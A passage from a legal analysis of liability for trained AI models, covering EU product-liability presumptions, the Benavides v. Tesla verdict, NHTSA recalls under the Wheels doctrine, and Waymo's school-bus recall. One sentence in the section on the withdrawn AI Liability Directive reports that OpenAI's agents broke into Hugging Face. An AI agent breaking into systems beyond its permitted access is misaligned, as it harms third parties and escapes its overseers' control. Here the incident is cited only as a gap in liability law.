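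Most disputes about trained models will probably be about whether proof is excessively difficult. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of technical complexity, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The pedestrian has to argue that proving her case is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain the features of the model that cause it.

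The maker may reply that the case cannot be so difficult if her expert could run 60 tests with a dummy. This argument partly undermines the maker's own defence, because those tests may then be good enough to prove the defect outright. It is more dangerous to a claimant whose tests show that she could investigate but don't settle what was wrong.

The claimant must also show that a defect is "likely". How much this standard helps her depends on the country. German judges ordinarily have to be firmly convinced of a fact, so "likely" is a much lower threshold for them. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule adds little there if "likely" means the same thing.

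### Proving that the defect caused the injury

Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A broken leg is a typical result when a robot fails to react to people stepping backwards, so she should be able to establish causation without further evidence.

The maker can rebut the presumption with the log. If the robot was moving at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 metres to stop. If the log shows that it was 0.3 metres away when she moved, no planner could have avoided the contact, however well it was trained.

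The log may leave the distance uncertain. In that case the tests can help to show how likely it is that the defect mattered. The faulty planner hit the dummy in 21 of 60 tests. Suppose a sound one would have hit it in 6, because some of the steps came too late for any robot. The share of collisions due to the defect is then

(21 − 6) / 21 ≈ 71%.

If a sound planner would have hit the dummy 14 times, the share falls to 33 percent, and the maker can argue that the defect probably made no difference. American courts use similar reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the accident, which the two sides will dispute.

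To rebut the presumption that the robot was defective, the maker doesn't have to explain its model either. It could file the results of 2,000 supervised trials in which people stepped backwards at different distances from the robot. If the robot stopped whenever it physically could, those results would be far more persuasive than an expert's account of its network.

### Objections to these rules

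Makers worry that disclosure will expose their trade secrets. A competitor that obtained the parameters of a good planner would have the product, and a list of training recordings would show it how to build another. Under the Directive, courts can restrict access to documents and hearings, or release only redacted versions. This protects logs and test reports fairly well. The pedestrian rarely needs a copy of the parameters, since she could not read them, so it is safer to leave them with the maker and have an independent expert run agreed tests on the maker's computers.

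A deeper worry is that liability will become nearly automatic. Every claim about a trained model is technically complex, and after an accident a defect may look likely. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, and the maker can contest every element, including the alleged difficulty. But the court can presume both the defect and the causal link if they are hard to prove and each looks likely. If each is 60 percent likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. The maker could then have to pay even though a defect in its product probably did not cause the injury.

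That problem also arises outside the Directive, because courts generally apply the standard of proof to each element of a claim separately. The case for easing the claimant's burden is that makers otherwise benefit from the opacity of their own products. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that opaque and adaptive AI systems put claimants at a systematic disadvantage in obtaining evidence, which makes liability law worse at both compensation and deterrence. A maker with thorough tests can rebut a presumption, so the rule falls hardest on companies that cannot show how their product behaves and gives them the most reason to find out.

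National courts may also apply the rules unevenly. The Directive lets member states decide how specific a disclosure request must be and what sanctions, apart from the presumption, apply when a company disobeys a disclosure order. The same robot could therefore be easier to challenge in Dublin than in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice can settle what "likely" and "excessive difficulties" mean once suitable cases reach it, but it cannot harmonise matters that the Directive leaves out.

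### American tools

If the accident had happened in Chicago, the pedestrian's lawyers could have demanded much more evidence before trial. In American discovery, each side can request documents, question witnesses under oath and inspect or test physical objects. Requests must be relevant and proportionate, and judges issue protective orders for secret material, as they did for Toyota's code. Cost is the main obstacle. If her injury is worth $60,000 and a software expert would charge $150,000, few lawyers will take the case, however strong it is.

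American law is also less strict about lost evidence. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. Under the Directive, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, and the article does not mention intent. However, the article covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a European company might argue that it cannot disclose a log it has deleted.

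To rely on the malfunction doctrine, the pedestrian would have to rule out other explanations for the accident. She would use the log to show that the brakes and sensors worked, the maintenance records to show that nobody had altered the robot, and the network records to show that no remote operator was steering it. The dummy tests would help to rule out the remaining explanation, that even a well-designed robot would have made the same error. Jurors may still decline to infer a defect, whereas a European court must presume one once the conditions of Article 10 are met.

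The judge may also exclude her expert's testimony. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 allows it only if it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, properly applied. Judges commonly ask whether a method has been tested and how often it goes wrong. Repeated trials with a dummy do well by those criteria, but attention maps do badly because they often pointed to the wrong road user in Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's simulations. Both sides therefore have reason to rely on evidence about behaviour.

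A related proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, concerns machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. For example, her lawyer might feed the robot's log to an AI program that reconstructs accidents and show the jury the output. The rule would require such output to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. Some critics fear it would encourage lawyers to offer AI output with no witness for the other side to question. The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. If it clears every remaining stage, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

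### What the jury saw in *Benavides*

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows these tools in use. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo.

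According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and didn't brake. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic braking. Autopilot's monitoring system had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. Tesla recorded the lockouts but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

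The strict liability claims that went to trial were for defective design and failure to warn. Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds before he reached it. One of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that automatic braking should have engaged, and another conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

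Much of the dispute was over a "collision snapshot", the recording of what the car's cameras had detected. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reconstructs what happened to it. The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its central database.

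Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the company had searched its indexes and storage and concluded that the car never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot computer. The hacker objected because that could start automatic updates and overwrite the evidence. He worked from a copy instead and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company hadn't thought it had the data and then found out that it did.

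The video that the hacker made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planning a path straight through the Tahoe. If the car had braked fully at 170 feet, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would still have hit the Tahoe, but at about 15 mph. A delay of half a second would have raised the impact speed to 34 mph. Tesla said the video proved that an attentive driver had time to react, and the plaintiffs said it proved that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. Nobody had to explain the network that recognised the pedestrian, because it had worked. If it had missed the pedestrian, the plaintiffs would have needed tests and comparisons as well as a recording.

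### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Tesla owes a third of that, or $19.5 million. CBT News puts Tesla's share of Angulo's compensation at $23.1 million, which implies a full amount of $70 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which the division of fault did not reduce, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

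Under the EU's Directive, a driver's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes to a bystander, so on the same findings Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation. European courts would almost certainly have set a much lower figure, though, and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiffs had no reliable expert evidence and that McGee alone caused the crash. It also argued that the dispute over the data was irrelevant and had misled the jury, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Bloom had already found insufficient evidence that Tesla withheld the data intentionally, though she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Electrek reports that she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations,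 which is hard to reconcile with that finding. In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the Chamber argues that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect these features, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused cars to brake for phantom threats.

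The point about phantom braking is fair and resembles the trade-off between the two releases in the fleet example. The argument from industry custom is weaker for the other two features, since General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a driver-facing camera and road restrictions since 2017. Tesla has a better argument about causation on road restrictions, because the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator.

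### Other crashes and official reports

Claimants who cannot explain a model will want to show that it has failed before. Tesla tried to exclude evidence of every crash that involved a different hardware or software version of Autopilot. If a model changes every few weeks, such a rule would leave almost no earlier crashes to compare. Yet retraining can change behaviour, so an older crash may be weak evidence of a defect in a newer release. A sensible test is to replay the same scene with both releases and see whether they make the same mistake.

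The Southern District of Florida admitted 211 crash reports from NHTSA, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a danger. It let the jury hear that Tesla had acknowledged 18 other accidents, but not the details of those accidents. It excluded the NTSB's board reports because federal law bars their use in civil lawsuits. For the same reason, people injured by a driverless taxi in Austin could not show a jury the NTSB's eventual report on the school bus incidents, even if it clearly identified the cause.

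### A recall as evidence

Suppose three months after the accident in Ghent, the maker recalls its robots and sends out a release retrained to detect people stepping backwards. Under Article 7 of the Directive, the pedestrian can use the recall as evidence of a defect, together with whatever the maker told the authorities about the fault.

An American court would probably not let a plaintiff use a recall made after the injury to prove a defect. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 excludes evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely, if a party offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves. It doesn't cover a recall that came before the injury. States have their own versions of the rule, and California's does not apply to strict liability claims.

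One exception to the federal rule lets a claimant use a later measure to prove that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes this. In *Benavides*, the Southern District of Florida admitted Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot for that purpose, although it noted that the question was largely moot because Tesla did not deny feasibility. If the robot's maker told an American jury that nobody could have trained the planner to handle backward steps, the pedestrian could introduce the retrained release to rebut this. A well-advised maker will concede feasibility and argue that the retrained robot is worse at something else.

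Many federal courts also distinguish repairs from investigations. The maker's replay of the accident through the original release is an investigation, so the pedestrian may be able to use it as evidence even if the jury never hears about the recall.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Articles 9 and 10 apply only to claims about defective products, so they don't help a patient who claims that a hospital used a diagnostic model carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

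The dispute returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and want the same for AI. She proposed a law that would also cover the testing and development of models. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has taken a similar view of the Act. But Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, is among those who see gaps.

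Van Sparrentak's comparison overlooks how much the new product rules already cover. If an AI system burns down a house, its maker is liable just as the maker of a charger would be. The stronger argument for further rules comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the Directive because it is a company. If the software was still in testing, its developer could also argue that it had never placed the product on the market, which is a complete defence.

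Kokalari's answer doesn't fill that gap. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but fines don't compensate the people who were injured. The Act can help them indirectly, because a breach of its safety requirements can create a presumption of defect under Article 10 of the new Product Liability Directive. This helps less for now because lawmakers have postponed a core part of the Act. A better argument for her side is that courts have barely begun to apply the directive, so nobody yet knows how many claims will fail for lack of proof. Parliament can ask for a new liability law, but only the Commission can formally propose one.

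## How American vehicle recalls handle driving behaviour

NHTSA can often seek a recall without explaining why the cars fail, which gives it an advantage over an injured claimant. That advantage comes from a 1966 statute and a court decision about truck wheels.

### From complaint to recall

The recall of Tesla's Autopilot in December 2023 went through every stage of the procedure.

1. NHTSA receives reports. Owners complain, anyone can file a petition, and since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance.
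2. In a preliminary evaluation, the agency asks the company for records and estimates how common and how dangerous the problem is. The Autopilot investigation began in August 2021, according to Teslarati.
3. In an engineering analysis, it tests vehicles and studies crashes in detail. NHTSA has to take this step before it can pursue a recall, as Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, explains, though a company can recall its own cars at any time. The Autopilot analysis identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part.
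4. The company decides whether to recall. NHTSA can order a recall, but it usually presents its concerns first. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) dates the first of its meetings with Tesla on Autopilot to 16 October 2023.
5. Within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, the company must file a Part 573 report, which describes the vehicles, the defect, its history and the remedy. Tesla filed on 12 December.
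6. The company provides the remedy free of charge and must notify owners within 60 days of filing. Tesla began on 10 February 2024, which was the sixtieth day.
7. The company reports its progress every quarter. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 89.7 percent of the 2,031,220 cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025, which left 23,728.

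The five-day deadline is harder to apply to learned behaviour. An engineer who finds a dangerous rule in the code knows that day what is wrong, but a company that screens its fleet's recordings for poor driving always has some failures on file and must judge when a few of them amount to a defect. The deadline runs from the company's own decision that a defect exists, so the company has some incentive to keep calling the failures isolated errors, although NHTSA can penalise it for delaying too long.

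### The *Wheels* decision

In the early 1960s General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that could fail suddenly. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with campers. The government gave the court sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and argued that their cause didn't matter. The trial judge agreed with the government, and GM appealed, arguing that only failures in trucks loaded within its limits should count.

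In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. If a part is expected to last as long as the vehicle, the government can prove a defect from the number of failures alone, unless the maker proves that they came from abuse or neglect it could not have foreseen. The court sent the case back for a trial on that question.

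This rule suits learned behaviour well. A model's parameters don't wear out, so the exclusion for ageing rarely applies, although it might come up if a camera is dirty or failing. If cars repeatedly enter junctions on red, NHTSA can rely on the recordings without examining the parameters. A later ruling by the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), describes the result as a rebuttable presumption that the whole class of vehicles is defective. The burden then moves to the manufacturer, which will find it harder to show that something else caused the failures if it can't explain its own model. The opacity that makes it harder for an injured claimant to win may therefore count against the manufacturer in a recall.

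The treatment of misuse matters for driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive driver. GM's lawyer had conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", and carmakers also know that drivers look at their phones. GM had attached a plate to each truck giving a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the trucks with these wheels were rated for 5,500 to 6,700. The court thought the plate might make even substantial overloading foreseeable. A regulator could similarly argue that the name "Autopilot" makes inattention foreseeable.

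*Wheels* is harder to apply to driving behaviour than to broken parts. In the 1980s the government tried and failed to prove that GM's X-Cars, a line of compact cars, had brakes that locked the rear wheels too early and caused skids. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's "circumstantial evidence of performance failure" with the broken wheels of the earlier case. Any car can skid, so a skid doesn't reveal a defect in the way a broken wheel does.

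When a trained planner drives badly, there is no broken part to examine, but there is often a recording. A video of a car driving through a red light is nearly as strong evidence of a defect as a broken wheel, because everyone agrees that the car should have stopped. A video of a car braking late for a man hidden behind plywood is weaker evidence, because people can disagree about when it should have braked. NHTSA therefore has stronger evidence when it investigates traffic violations than when it investigates poor judgement.

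### Counting failures when every car runs the same model

In the GM case, each wheel failed separately. Cars that share a frozen model, by contrast, all have the same weakness, but it shows only in the scenes that trigger it.

Suppose 500,000 cars run one release, and each meets 20 red lights a day. One light in 100,000 hangs at an odd angle that the model misreads, and the cars drive through half of those. The fleet then runs

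500,000 × 20 × (1/100,000) × (1/2) = 50

red lights a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The average owner would see it happen once in 10,000 days, which is about 27 years. Almost every owner could truthfully say that the car has never done it.

The recall would still have to cover all 500,000 cars. Toyota expected very few of the cars in its seat-sensor recall to have the fault, but here every car has it, so inspecting individual cars would achieve nothing.

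Whether 50 failures a day is "significant" depends on the denominator. The D.C. Circuit listed several considerations, including the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safe operation. The release fails at 5 in every million red lights, but at half of all oddly angled ones. The maker will prefer the first figure because it makes the problem look negligible, and may add that human drivers run red lights far more often.

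The second figure seems the better guide for a recall, where the question is whether to repair a known hazard. But the first still matters because retraining can do harm elsewhere, as in the fleet example. *Wheels* allows that argument, since the court said the law requires common sense about cost and doesn't require parts that never fail.

NHTSA must also show that a defect poses an unreasonable risk. Its 2016 guidance on automated vehicles quotes another GM case, which treats a defect that is "systematic and is prevalent in a particular class" of vehicles as an unreasonable risk unless the maker shows otherwise. A weakness in a model that many vehicles share is systematic almost by definition. The guidance adds that some defects, such as those that cause a loss of control, count as safety-related even if they are likely to cause few accidents.

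A carmaker could instead argue that its driving model is defective only at certain junctions, or only at night, and offer to block its use in those conditions. The *Wheels* court similarly accepted that the same part could be defective in police cars and sound in family cars, because the police use their cars differently.

### Three Tesla recalls

Tesla has recalled its driving software for three rather different kinds of defect.

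| Recall | Cars | Stated defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stop, January 2022 | 53,822 | A function let the car pass through an all-way stop without halting | An update that disabled the function |
| Full Self-Driving Beta, February 2023 | 362,758 | The car might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping, enter on a steady yellow light without due caution, or respond too little to changes in the speed limit | An update meant to improve its behaviour in those situations |
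| Autopilot, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | The system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers | An update with more prominent alerts, extra checks on the driver, and suspension for repeated inattention |

Tesla had chosen to program the rolling stop and could switch it off. It could not do the same with any of the four behaviours in the February 2023 recall. The software at that time combined trained networks with a great deal of written code, and the remedy had to make the car drive better, which is harder to define and check than removing a feature. Tesla recalled the cars at NHTSA's request but said it disagreed with the agency's analysis.

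The Autopilot recall dealt with the driver's conduct. NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in certain circumstances insufficient for a system that requires constant supervision, and it closed its engineering analysis once the recall was under way. This finding applies the reasoning about foreseeable misuse in *Wheels* to software. Focusing on drivers also let NHTSA and Tesla leave aside whether the trained parts of Autopilot had driven badly. If drivers are not watching, Tesla can address the danger by changing how it monitors them, and rules about alerts and suspensions are easier to read and test than trained parameters.

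However, controls on drivers don't stop the software from making mistakes, and drivers may evade those controls. Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. According to Tesla, one part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

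### Investigations of Tesla's driving software

NHTSA has also opened several investigations into how Tesla's cars drive. Two have ended without a recall.

| Behaviour | Vehicles | Incidents known to NHTSA | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking suddenly on a clear road | 695,000 | About 25,900 reports, no crashes | Closed in June 2026 |
| Hitting objects while the owner moves the car by phone | Nearly 2.6 million | About 100 crashes, no injuries | Closed in April 2026 |
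| Failing to detect poor visibility or warn the driver in time | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | 9 crashes, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis opened in March 2026 |
| Running red lights and using the wrong lane | 2.88 million | 80 complaints and reports by December 2025 | Preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 |
| Speeding in school zones | About 1,000 robotaxis | 4 reports, no crashes | Petition opened in October 2026 |

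The problem that drew by far the most reports did not lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes Teslas that slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. About 3.7 percent of the cars were affected, easily a significant number under *Wheels*. But the agency saw little hazard because the cars stayed in their lanes, drivers could override the braking with the accelerator, and nobody had crashed. The pattern of reports partly matched Tesla's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After Tesla updated the software in early 2022, complaints gradually fell, to 19 in 2025.

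The investigation into Actually Smart Summon, the phone-controlled feature, ended similarly. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the crashes mostly caused minor damage at low speed. Tesla sent out six updates during the investigation. According to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), one update improved how the car perceived moving gates, and another added object detections from a separate neural network. Tesla thus changed a learned behaviour in millions of cars without a recall while NHTSA was investigating it. In both cases, NHTSA stated that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

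The investigation of poor visibility is more serious. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Full Self-Driving (FSD) failed to recognise that glare or something in the air, such as dust, had impaired its cameras, or it warned the driver only just before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives Tesla's estimate that a later update might have affected 3 of the 9 known crashes. Tesla began work on that update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

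The count of failures in this investigation may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes that some went unreported as a result. NHTSA (2025) had already opened an audit in August 2025 of crash reports that Tesla submitted late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had since fixed. Under *Wheels*, the government does not have to prove the cause of failures, but it still needs a reliable count of them, which for software comes mostly from the manufacturer.

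The broadest investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, and at least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the failure was repeatable. One would expect such repetition from a frozen model that keeps encountering the same misleading scene. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem at that junction. If the repair was specific to Joppa, the cars may still fail at similar junctions elsewhere.

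The investigation also covers cars that were still driving straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the behaviours in the February 2023 recall. Since that recall, Tesla had replaced much of the written code for city driving with a neural network. The earlier remedy may have failed, or the new network may have learned the behaviour anew. An investigator has to test each release to find out which happened.

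Tesla classifies FSD as a system that the driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA accepts that the driver remains responsible, and therefore asks whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. It also asked for the number of miles driven with FSD engaged each month, which would let it calculate incidents per mile.

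The school-zone petition concerns Tesla's robotaxis, so a human driver's behaviour is not at issue. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency received the petition on 23 September and opened a review on 9 October. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA has agreed only to evaluate the petition and may still deny it. Three videos are weak evidence of how often the robotaxis speed, but they may justify a test because the robotaxis share a driving model. If NHTSA drove one past the same school at the same hour and it sped again, the result would probably apply to every car with the same software release and sensors. Some of the vehicles are Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a passenger who noticed the speed could not simply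 brake.

### Crash reports that the public cannot read

A crash with a driving system engaged is not necessarily a failure of that system. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to the Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), the car had reportedly been using driver assistance, and NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that the NTSB later found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

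Outsiders often can't make that distinction because companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of their crash reports confidential, including the software version and the description of what happened. Hill and Parkinson identified three more deaths from federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA*, November 2026).

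The complaint is especially strong for learned behaviour. Without the software version and a description of the crash, people outside the company and NHTSA can't tell whether ten similar crashes involve one release or ten, or whether a car misread a junction or its driver pressed the wrong pedal. Companies have secrets worth protecting, such as how their software detects objects, and NHTSA sees the full reports. But a version number reveals very little about how a model works, so competitors would probably gain little from it.

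In an investigation, a company that claims confidentiality must mark each passage it wants withheld, explain why, and supply a redacted version for the public. The agency can check these claims, although the company first decides what to redact.

### Whether an update is a "recall"

Tesla delivered the remedies in all three recalls over the internet. In February 2023 Elon Musk wrote that calling such an update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The word does suggest that owners must bring their cars back. It also groups a change to an alert with a fuel tank that may catch fire, which can mislead buyers who compare companies by their number of recalls. Updates also reach more cars. A Senate report cited in *Wheels* found that about 75 percent of owners responded to recalls with free repairs, compared with the 98.8 percent that Tesla reached for Autopilot. A company might add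 that the paperwork and bad publicity that come with the label discourage quick improvements.

Regulators say that the duty to file a recall depends on the defect, not on how the company repairs it. The statute's main provisions require "notification" and a "remedy", and neither word implies a workshop visit. Once a company files, it has to describe the defect publicly, tell every owner and report its progress, and dealers may not deliver affected new cars until they are repaired. If Tesla sent the same update without filing, it would trigger none of these requirements.

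The *Wheels* case shows why it matters whether a manufacturer calls a problem a defect. In 1969 GM wrote to truck owners about the danger of overloading and offered some of them free wheels "as a matter of customer relations", but it never admitted a defect. The D.C. Circuit held that these letters didn't satisfy the law, partly because owners of trucks without campers might have concluded that their wheels were safe. Rules from 1973 require a notice to state outright that a safety defect exists. Congress had created the duty to notify after hearing that some manufacturers told owners only that their cars needed unspecified "improvements". Release notes that promise "smoother handling of intersections" would be a modern equivalent.

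Musk has a fair point about the word "recall", and Congress could replace it with "safety update" without harming anyone. The case for dropping the duties that come with a recall is much weaker, especially for learned behaviour. Drivers who supervise the software learn from experience when to distrust it, and a retrained release can suddenly make that experience out of date. A public filing also links a dangerous behaviour to particular software versions, a connection that people injured by those versions would otherwise struggle to establish.

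The harder problem is deciding which updates need a filing. A company that retrains its model every few weeks reduces some risks with nearly every release. Owners would soon ignore recall notices if every such release counted as a recall, but exempting them all would let a company repair a deadly defect among many small changes without disclosing it. Under the statute, a defect requires a filing when it poses an unreasonable risk, and the two investigations that NHTSA closed in 2026 suggest that the agency will tolerate unannounced repairs when the hazard is low.

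For more serious behaviour, NHTSA has started asking companies to justify making changes without a recall. In the Autopilot recall query, it set out to examine why Tesla had left some apparently related updates out of the recall. Its letter of December 2025 requires Tesla to list past and planned changes related to traffic violations, much as Waymo had to for school buses, and to state whether it will file a recall for each or give its technical or legal reasons for not doing so. If the driving rules were written in code, Tesla could identify the changed lines and what they do. But a retrained network may run fewer red lights because of recordings that engineers added for some other purpose, and Tesla would then have to decide whether an unintended improvement was a remedy.

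## Checking that a software remedy has changed the behaviour

If a truck's wheels are liable to break, fitting sound ones removes the defect from that truck. The maker can then measure its progress by counting repaired trucks, and its quarterly reports to NHTSA give that count but not the number of failures since the repair.

Counting the cars that have received the remedy is also enough for some software. Once Tesla had confirmed on a few cars that its update disabled the rolling stop, it only had to install the update on the rest. A retrained model needs more checking, because every car can have the new parameters and still misjudge some of the scenes that led to the recall, or similar ones. The new model may also get something wrong that the old one got right.

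Waymo's recall over stopped school buses is the best public example. Waymo had updated all the affected cars more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Recall completion is usually measured by the share of affected cars that have received the remedy, so the recall already counted as complete when Waymo filed it.

### How the cars came to pass school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025 because of one media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been similar incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

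Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the history.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of a release that changes how the cars predict what other road users intend to do |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
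| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a hotfix, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

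After a car slowed or stopped for the bus, the new prediction method sometimes indicated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. An older feature, meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of such vehicles, then made the car move off. That feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour.

The filing does not state which of these parts Waymo had trained and which its engineers had written, but it gives some clues.

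| Part of the system | What the filing states | Learned or written? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting other road users | Waymo changed the method in the August release | Probably learned |
| Making way for priority vehicles | Waymo designed this feature, which predates the release | People chose the goal. They may have coded it as a rule or trained the system to follow it. |
| The repair | Making way no longer takes priority over staying put for a school bus | Possibly a written priority, possibly retraining |

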